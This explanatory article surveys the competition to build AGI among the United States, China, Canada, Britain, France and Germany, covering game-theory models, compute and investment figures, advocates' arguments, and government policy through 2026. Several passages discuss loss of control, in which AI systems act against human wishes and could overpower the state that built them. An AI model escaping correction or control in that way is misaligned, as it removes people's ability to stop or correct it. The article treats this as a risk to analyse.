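# The race to AGI among the United States, China, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany

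## What a race to AGI is and who could win one

The race to AGI is the competition among companies and governments to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest systems. Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany also have AI companies and public programmes, but on a much smaller scale. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan. Scholars disagree, partly over definitions, about whether there is a race.

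Definitions of AGI vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that it match them on most cognitive tasks. Loose definitions are probably one reason a few researchers think AGI has already arrived, but in a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, estimates of the arrival date have quickly become earlier since then.

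Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase may not mean ASI in an American government document. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run such models.

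### What turns competition into a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI serve mainly to speed up its own development and get to AGI before anyone else. Such an actor therefore avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Heavy spending alone does not meet this definition. A government that subsidises AI for its hospitals and factories may be competing hard without racing to AGI.

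A race needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in a footnote that nobody runs a GDP race, because growth has no end point and the country in second place keeps growing. Most technology is like this. AI would be different if the first to succeed gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the term familiar, wrote of "complete world domination". Second place would be worth very little if AGI brought such an advantage. Otherwise, the losers could catch up, and in the meantime they could band together against the winner.

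AGI, which could do most or all human labour, is supposed to let one state dominate others. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up research and economic growth, and the state that controls them would turn its wealth and technology into military power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add two conditions for this to happen. The gain in military capability must be sudden, since a gradual one would give other states time to build their own systems or attack the project. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons cannot be dominated.

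These conditions are demanding, and Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is the clearest candidate for meeting them. A state might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by inventing it first. So if the "race to AGI" has a finish line, it may lie some way beyond AGI.

The case for racing also assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it matters a great deal which country builds it first, and that another country is trying to build it or soon will be. Proponents usually defend the second assumption by pointing to what an authoritarian state might do with lasting dominance. The third doesn't have to be true to cause a race, because two governments could each race only because each believes the other is racing.

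The race also carries the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the danger is large because the prize is large. A system able to overpower the armed forces of a great power could also overpower the state that built it. Rendall and colleagues observe that at most one party can win such a race, but no one wins if the first to finish loses control of its system.

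### A race as a game

A simple game-theory model of the race has two states, A and B, each of which chooses once whether to race or hold back. The numbers below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to represent the pro-racing view and then argue against it. Only the order of the numbers matters, with 4 the best outcome for a state and 0 the worst.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
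| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back, since B will dominate it, and 2 by racing, so A still races. B reasons the same way, and both race. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in the table, and it leaves each side with 2 when both could have had 3. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

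The payoff for racing alone could be 2 instead of 4. For example, a state that wins the race might have an even chance of losing control of its AI and value that outcome at 0, which would halve its expected payoff.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B races, A still does better by racing. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because its payoff is 3 instead of 2. The game has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side races only if it fears the other will.

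The fear can be given a number. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A holds back only if *p* is above two-thirds. At fifty-fifty A races, although it would rather that nobody did. In the first table racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, and this is larger than 3*p* for every possible *p*. Even certainty that B will hold back does not persuade A to do the same. (The two-thirds depends on the numbers chosen. The contrast between the tables does not.)

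The danger of losing control should also lower the payoff when both sides race. The game remains a trust dilemma as long as that payoff stays above 0. If it falls below 0, because both governments judge a shared race to be worse than domination by the rival, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

The difference matters for policy because the two games have different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on an agreement even if it is sure the other will comply. An agreement therefore needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs, and a government that cannot arrange them has reason to try to win. In a trust dilemma, good inspection may be enough, because it lets each side see what the other is doing and so raises *p*.

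Katzke and Futerman think that states which understood the dangers of superintelligence would be in a trust dilemma, and they recommend a verification system. They also argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That last claim may be wrong, since the companies that train frontier models also sell them, and use the same kinds of chips for both.

Which table is right depends on whether the entry for racing alone is nearer to 4 or to 2. That in turn depends on how likely the winner is to gain dominance and keep control, which game theory cannot determine. The tables also leave out how much safety each side gives up for speed, a tradeoff researchers have modelled formally since 2013.

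### Who has the means

Katzke and Futerman argue that only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could enter such a race, which to them means the United States with its allies, and possibly China. More recent figures fit that judgement. The investment figures and model counts below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The compute shares for the United States and China come from *Geopolitics of AI*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022.

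| Country | Leading developer | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | 50 | $285.9 billion | 72% |
| China | Alibaba | 30 | $12.4 billion | about 10% |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 1 | $5.9 billion | part of the remaining 18% |
| France | Mistral AI | 1 | $4.4 billion | part of the EU's share, under 5% |
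| Canada | Cohere | 1 | $4.3 billion | part of the remaining 18% |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | 0 | $3.9 billion | part of the EU's share, under 5% |

Of the six countries, only the United States and China are at the frontier of AI. Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany are middle powers, states that have real influence but lack the means to match either country on their own.

"Notable" models are those that Epoch AI's staff select for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being widely cited, so the column does not count every model. In 2025, OpenAI had the most notable models in the United States (19) and Alibaba had the most in China (11). The choice of developer for the other four countries is a matter of judgement, and the German company is best known for image generators, which are not general-purpose systems. The European Union's compute share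 comes from NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which draws on an older Epoch AI dataset of computing clusters.

Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory, is hard to assign to one country because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Stanford HAI classifies its research under Google when counting models by organisation, and the British total of one model probably reflects the same practice.

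The investment column is a poor guide to which countries are at the frontier. The four middle powers together attracted $18.4 billion of private investment in 2025, about 50% more than China. But Stanford HAI cautions that its data leave out Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. China's models are better evidence of its position, as Chinese and American systems have traded the top place several times since early 2025.

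Estimates of China's compute are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, by two independent calculations, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of Chinese developers. That would be about 16% of Stanford HAI's global figure of 17.1 million at the end of 2025, though ChinaTalk is confident of its estimate only to within a factor of ten. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Older figures of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from Epoch AI's cluster data of May 2025.

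*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent computing power from abroad. According to NDTV, the Chinese company ByteDance has access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider. American firms also run data centres in other countries. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* estimates that 90% of the world's computing power is under American and Chinese control, while Epoch AI's figures show 82% located in the two countries, so the middle powers have an even smaller share when computing power is counted by control. The United States and China both depend on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

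Most of this capacity belongs to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI calculates that the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. That is a fourteenth of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. A company therefore seems likely to reach AGI first, if anyone does. People who speak of America or China winning assume that a government could direct what the company built.

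## The United States and the case for getting there first

Much of the American case for racing comes from people who have worked at AI companies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related case four months later in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In its strongest form the argument has six premises:

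1. Developers can build AGI soon, and superintelligence not long afterwards.
2. A state that controls such systems while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An authoritarian state with that advantage could make its rule permanent, at home and abroad.
4. China is trying to build AGI, or will try once its leaders see what is at stake.
5. No treaty could reliably stop the contest before somebody wins it.
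6. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down for safety, and a country in a close race cannot.

If all six are true, the United States should try to reach AGI first and by a wide margin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list the first four as the assumptions its supporters need. Aschenbrenner supplies the other two, which answer the objection that hurrying towards a dangerous technology is reckless.

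### Why winning would matter

Several heads of AI companies have said that AGI is near. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called human-level AI "probably three to five years away". According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards through what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AGI systems do AI research themselves and each generation speeds up work on the next.

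Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that the winner of the race would dominate. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions and better sensors. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to a lead of 20 or 30 years.

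Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not show that a technological lead can defeat a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, because better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage warheads, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The claim of complete dominance depends on these conjectures about weapons that nobody has built.

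The third premise concerns what a dictator would do with such power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could rebel. Robotic forces that obeyed one person would remove this danger, and AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and writes that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate". Aschenbrenner argues that nobody knows which values are right and that free societies can correct their mistakes, so his worry is not simply that "our values are better". This is a good reason to keep such power from the Chinese Communist Party, and also a reason to worry about an American president with an obedient robot army. Aschenbrenner mostly hopes that the constitutional system will hold in that case.

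He was forecasting what China would do "if and when" the party recognised the importance of AGI. He thought it could then compete by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States possessed. Its chips cost perhaps two or three times as much for the same performance, which he thought it could afford. He estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal them. Because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, his programme begins with securing the laboratories.

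### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thinks that, to avoid losing control of AI, the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making systems more capable to making them safe. He calls this "cashing in" part of a lead. With a two-year lead, the country could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, and he doubts that anyone would accept that.

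The idea makes safety a reason to hurry, which makes it the most attractive part of the case. But it is hard to reconcile with his reason for rejecting treaties. He thinks an agreement would collapse because a few months' advantage might decide everything, so each side would be tempted to cheat. A leader deciding whether to give up six months of its lead would be tempted to keep them for the same reason. The leader would also need to know how far ahead it was. And because American companies compete with one another, the country could be two years ahead while its top laboratory might be only weeks ahead of the next.

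Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. He sees no comparable margin in a contest over superintelligence. He proposes instead that the United States negotiate once its victory is certain but before it is complete. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. China would have to trust a promise from a country about to become strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentive to strike first would be "tremendous" in the meantime.

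### A coalition, and a different case for speed

Amodei's version, which he presents as a guess, gives allies a larger role. In what he calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain. Even a temporary advantage might be enough at first, and the best outcome would be an "eternal 1991" in which democracies permanently had the upper hand.

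Part of the plan now exists. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in June 2026. An EU spokesman said European legislation was "not up for negotiation", so the coalition does not have a single policy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention two other arguments for speed, which apply no matter who wins. The first is that AGI might cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. The second is that researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, both as subjects to study and as help with the research. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety work as well.

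The political scientist Sarah Kreps adds a third in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Quick and visible progress would shorten this period. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and fewer crises would start by mistake.

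Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training. A race makes such openness less likely, because a state that reveals its progress may help its rivals, and she concedes that openness can be a prisoner's dilemma. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so the conditions she fears could last a long time. She argues for building AGI quickly and in the open, but gives no particular reason for the United States to win. She asks governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that the speed is itself a danger.

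### Government policy since 2024

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

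The comparison with the Manhattan Project was loose. The Army ran the original in secret, whereas the commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts and to fund "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies" (*U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, 2024). Two commissioners were still promoting the idea in a February interview with Axios (2025), at a time when both parties were keen to outcompete China and few people in power wanted to regulate AI.

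The Trump administration took up the goal of winning but chose other means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan's three parts were faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The administration relied on private companies and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues single out. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kreps approves because outsiders can inspect such models. Aschenbrenner's reasoning suggests a case against them, since China would not need to steal a frontier model that an American company had published.

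In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems that can speed up research. It is a large science programme, and AGI is not its stated purpose.

On 4 October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force is a committee, although its name suggests a project to build superintelligence. Trump told it to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according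 to *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026). Five days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. It will also examine how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he comes from corporate law and financial regulation and is not an AI researcher.

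Whether this counts as racing to AGI depends on how strictly one applies Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition. The government has resisted rules that might slow American developers, and it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, though it licenses some exports. They associate both policies with racing, but building AGI is not the declared aim of any of the programmes above. In 2025 they judged that the rhetoric had moved towards a race but that a race had not yet begun. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and points out that commercial deals and looser export controls are not the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

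### Who pays

Private companies pay for almost all of it. The table compares the federal contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counted with two private plans. Stargate is a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from private investors, led by OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank. The capital spending figure comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

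| Who pays | For what | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | AI contracts and grants | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Stargate's investors | Data centres for OpenAI | Four years from 2025 | $500 billion (planned) | $125 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | All capital spending | 2026 | About $725 billion (planned) | $725 billion |

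The four companies planned to spend over 400 times as much in 2026 as the government had spent in an average year. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' total includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and the federal figure stops in 2024 and probably misses classified work. But no plausible correction would close the gap. Brookings (2026) gives a similar estimate of more than $700 billion for the same companies and Oracle, much of it for AI infrastructure. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $35 billion today, which is about a twentieth of what these companies planned to spend in one year.

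Spending like this makes sense only if investors expect enormous returns, and the prospect of AGI is one reason to expect them. The argument that the country must win makes the investment look safer, because a government that believes it is less likely to regulate the companies heavily and more likely to become a customer. The companies know this, and OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

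The investment in turn strengthens the national argument, because every new data centre makes AGI look closer and gives officials a larger lead to protect. Aschenbrenner has a stake in both the argument and the investment. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis, and a course page at Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. This doesn't make his argument worse, but people who profit when others believe AGI is near are not ideal judges of how near it is. They include most of the executives whose forecasts support the first premise.

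### How the administration answered calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, who two years earlier had wanted democracies to build AI quickly, called on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "we're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI but blamed "a lot of negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help with the risks, and that he gave no details of any regulation.

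Trump was blunter on 14 September, during a telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference. "It's a hoax," he said. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." On social media Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

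David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had the opposite complaint. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since they concern the same companies. Sacks also told the companies to slow down by themselves if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This advice misses the problem Amodei was trying to solve, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not.

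Trump returned to the subject on 26 September, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and rejecting any pooling of efforts with Beijing: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a large lead makes it possible to slow down, but Trump treats it as a reason not to. The lead may not have been so large, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

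Bessent was more careful in remarks for a New York audience on 10 November, saying the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He hoped they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". But he said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His proposals for managing the risks of competition did not include slowing down.

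At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen later that month, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful". These remarks, reported by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, were milder than "a hoax", but the policy was the same.

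Congress was divided and had done little to regulate AI by mid-September, according to The Straits Times, though some lawmakers agreed that development should slow. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, went further in November. She shared a new essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, which warned that people might not keep control of superintelligence, and asked how many more such warnings Congress needed. She wanted Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and said this could not wait until 2027.

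## China's aims and spending, and whether it is racing

Americans who argue for racing assume that China wants AGI too, or soon will. Some of the best-known Chinese founders say they want AGI or superintelligence, but the Chinese government writes mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Whether China is racing therefore depends partly on whose aims count as China's.

### What the government says it wants

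In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition. The 2030 goal is industrial leadership, which a country could achieve without building anything close to human-level AI, but people who believe that China is racing often cite it as evidence.

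The "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, set targets for the use of AI but none for AGI. The government wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across six areas that include science, industry and public administration.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, mentions AGI in only one clause. A draft referred to AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. After encouraging work on multimodal systems, AI agents, robots and swarms of cooperating machines, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to the translation in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about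 AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

Much of the commentary is about the word "explore". Trivium China, a consultancy, thinks Beijing may doubt that scaling, the method of training ever larger models with more data and compute, is the only way to more general AI. Officials may also be reluctant to tie national strategy to an idea that experts still dispute. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, likewise finds no near-term timeline in the clause and no confidence in any single approach. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the most important invention in history got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Its author suspects that the plan's drafters don't understand what AGI means, but still finds the clause concerning. A commenter on the post adds that a five-year plan sets top-level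 priorities, which usually feed into the criteria for promotion. If so, even a brief mention of AGI may influence what ambitious officials do.

The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also hard to translate, because *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". A reader of "general-purpose AI" will think of a system that handles many kinds of task, as chatbots already do, rather than a machine that matches the best humans at everything. This explains why commentators disagree about whether the clause is new; they mostly differ over which uses of the phrase count. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls it the first since a brief mention at a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. A commenter on LessWrong traces the phrase to Chinese AI plans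 from 2017 onwards, but thinks "general-purpose" is the better translation.

The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing has put the spread of practical applications first and is not focusing exclusively on the frontier. That leaves room for frontier work, since a government can subsidise factory robots and frontier models at the same time. In EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the part on industry opens with upgrading traditional industries, and "Industries of the Future" come in the next chapter. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written before the plan was adopted, Arcesati expected large bets on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces. She also thought that Beijing saw AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so an emphasis on applications does not mean that Chinese leaders think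 AI is ordinary.

The Chinese government's diplomacy presents AI as something to share. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). At the same event, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so neither the United States nor Canada was a founding member. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, described a purpose unrelated to AGI, saying that the new body gave developing countries more of a voice in governing AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*).

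Four days earlier, a reporter had asked Lin about the view that China was courting poorer countries to dominate AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, Lin replied that China opposes "technological blockade" and is ready to share its experience with everyone. He may well have meant it, but self-interest would have led to the same answer, because a country with too few advanced chips gains more than most when technology moves freely.

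### What the founders say they want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, which he said might be two, five or ten years away. He said the company's problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, and had never been money. Liang wanted Chinese companies to make original discoveries after years of following American ones. That is a kind of national ambition, but he said little about beating the United States to AGI.

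DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the model underneath R1 at about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries and earlier experiments, but many investors took it as the cost of building a frontier model and wondered why American companies were spending so much more. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company on an American stock exchange.

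The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development* describes a mixed reception for DeepSeek in other countries. Its app was reportedly the most downloaded free app in the United States, but South Korea, Australia and Taiwan advised public employees to stop using it. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry, and R1 probably did more than any Chinese policy document to convince Americans that they were in a close race.

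Yet R1 came from DeepSeek, a company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, and there is no good public evidence that the state ordered or directed the work. The government embraced the company afterwards, and Liang was among the business leaders who met Xi in February 2025. Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025) reports that when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about DeepSeek's success that month, he talked about open-source technology and help for developing countries. Liang, by contrast, had described DeepSeek's work as a step towards AGI.

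Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, went further than DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu treated AGI as certain and as a milestone on the way to superintelligence.

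In October 2025, a public call sought to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, opposed the call by citing Wu's roadmap and "over 53 billion dollars in investments". The institute argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper dates the roadmap to shortly after the call, but Wu spoke about a month before it, so he was not announcing that China would continue despite the call.

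The $53 billion that Alibaba promised in February 2025 was a three-year budget for cloud and AI infrastructure, not for superintelligence. The company rents much of that infrastructure to customers. Wu was speaking to those customers, and a cloud company benefits if they believe they will need enormous amounts of computing. The roadmap is good evidence that a large Chinese company takes superintelligence seriously enough to plan around it in public, but it is weaker evidence of how the company divides its money and very little evidence of what the state intends.

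### Where the money goes

No single figure covers Chinese spending on AI, because the central government, provinces, cities, state banks and companies all contribute. The table lists some of the larger items. The ByteDance figure comes from a *Financial Times* report of December 2025.

| Who pays | For what | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State investment funds | Stakes in AI companies | 2000–2023 | $184 billion (Stanford HAI's estimate) |
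| National chip fund, third phase | Chipmaking | From 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) |
| National AI industry fund | AI companies | From 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) |
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI infrastructure | Three years from 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) |
| ByteDance | All capital spending | 2026 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion, planned) |

The rows can't be added into a total, partly because the chip fund is one of the main backers of the AI industry fund, but they show that the Chinese state invests much more in AI than the American one. Chinese state funds put in an average of nearly $8 billion a year, against $1.7 billion a year in American federal contracts and grants. The comparison is loose, since the periods differ and buying a stake in a company is different from paying it to do a job.

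Among companies, the gap is reversed. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about forty times that in 2026, or about ten times as much each on average. If AGI takes vast amounts of compute to build, Chinese companies are not spending as though they expect to build it first. But they might spend more if they could buy more chips, which was Liang's complaint, so low spending doesn't prove low ambition.

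Cities and provinces subsidise AI too. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers to help companies rent computing power. This is tiny compared with the national funds, but many other local governments have similar schemes. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that run on Chinese chips. These subsidies spread computing power among many users and favour domestic suppliers. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would more likely concentrate its best chips in a few laboratories and care little about who made them.

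### The argument that Americans made up the race

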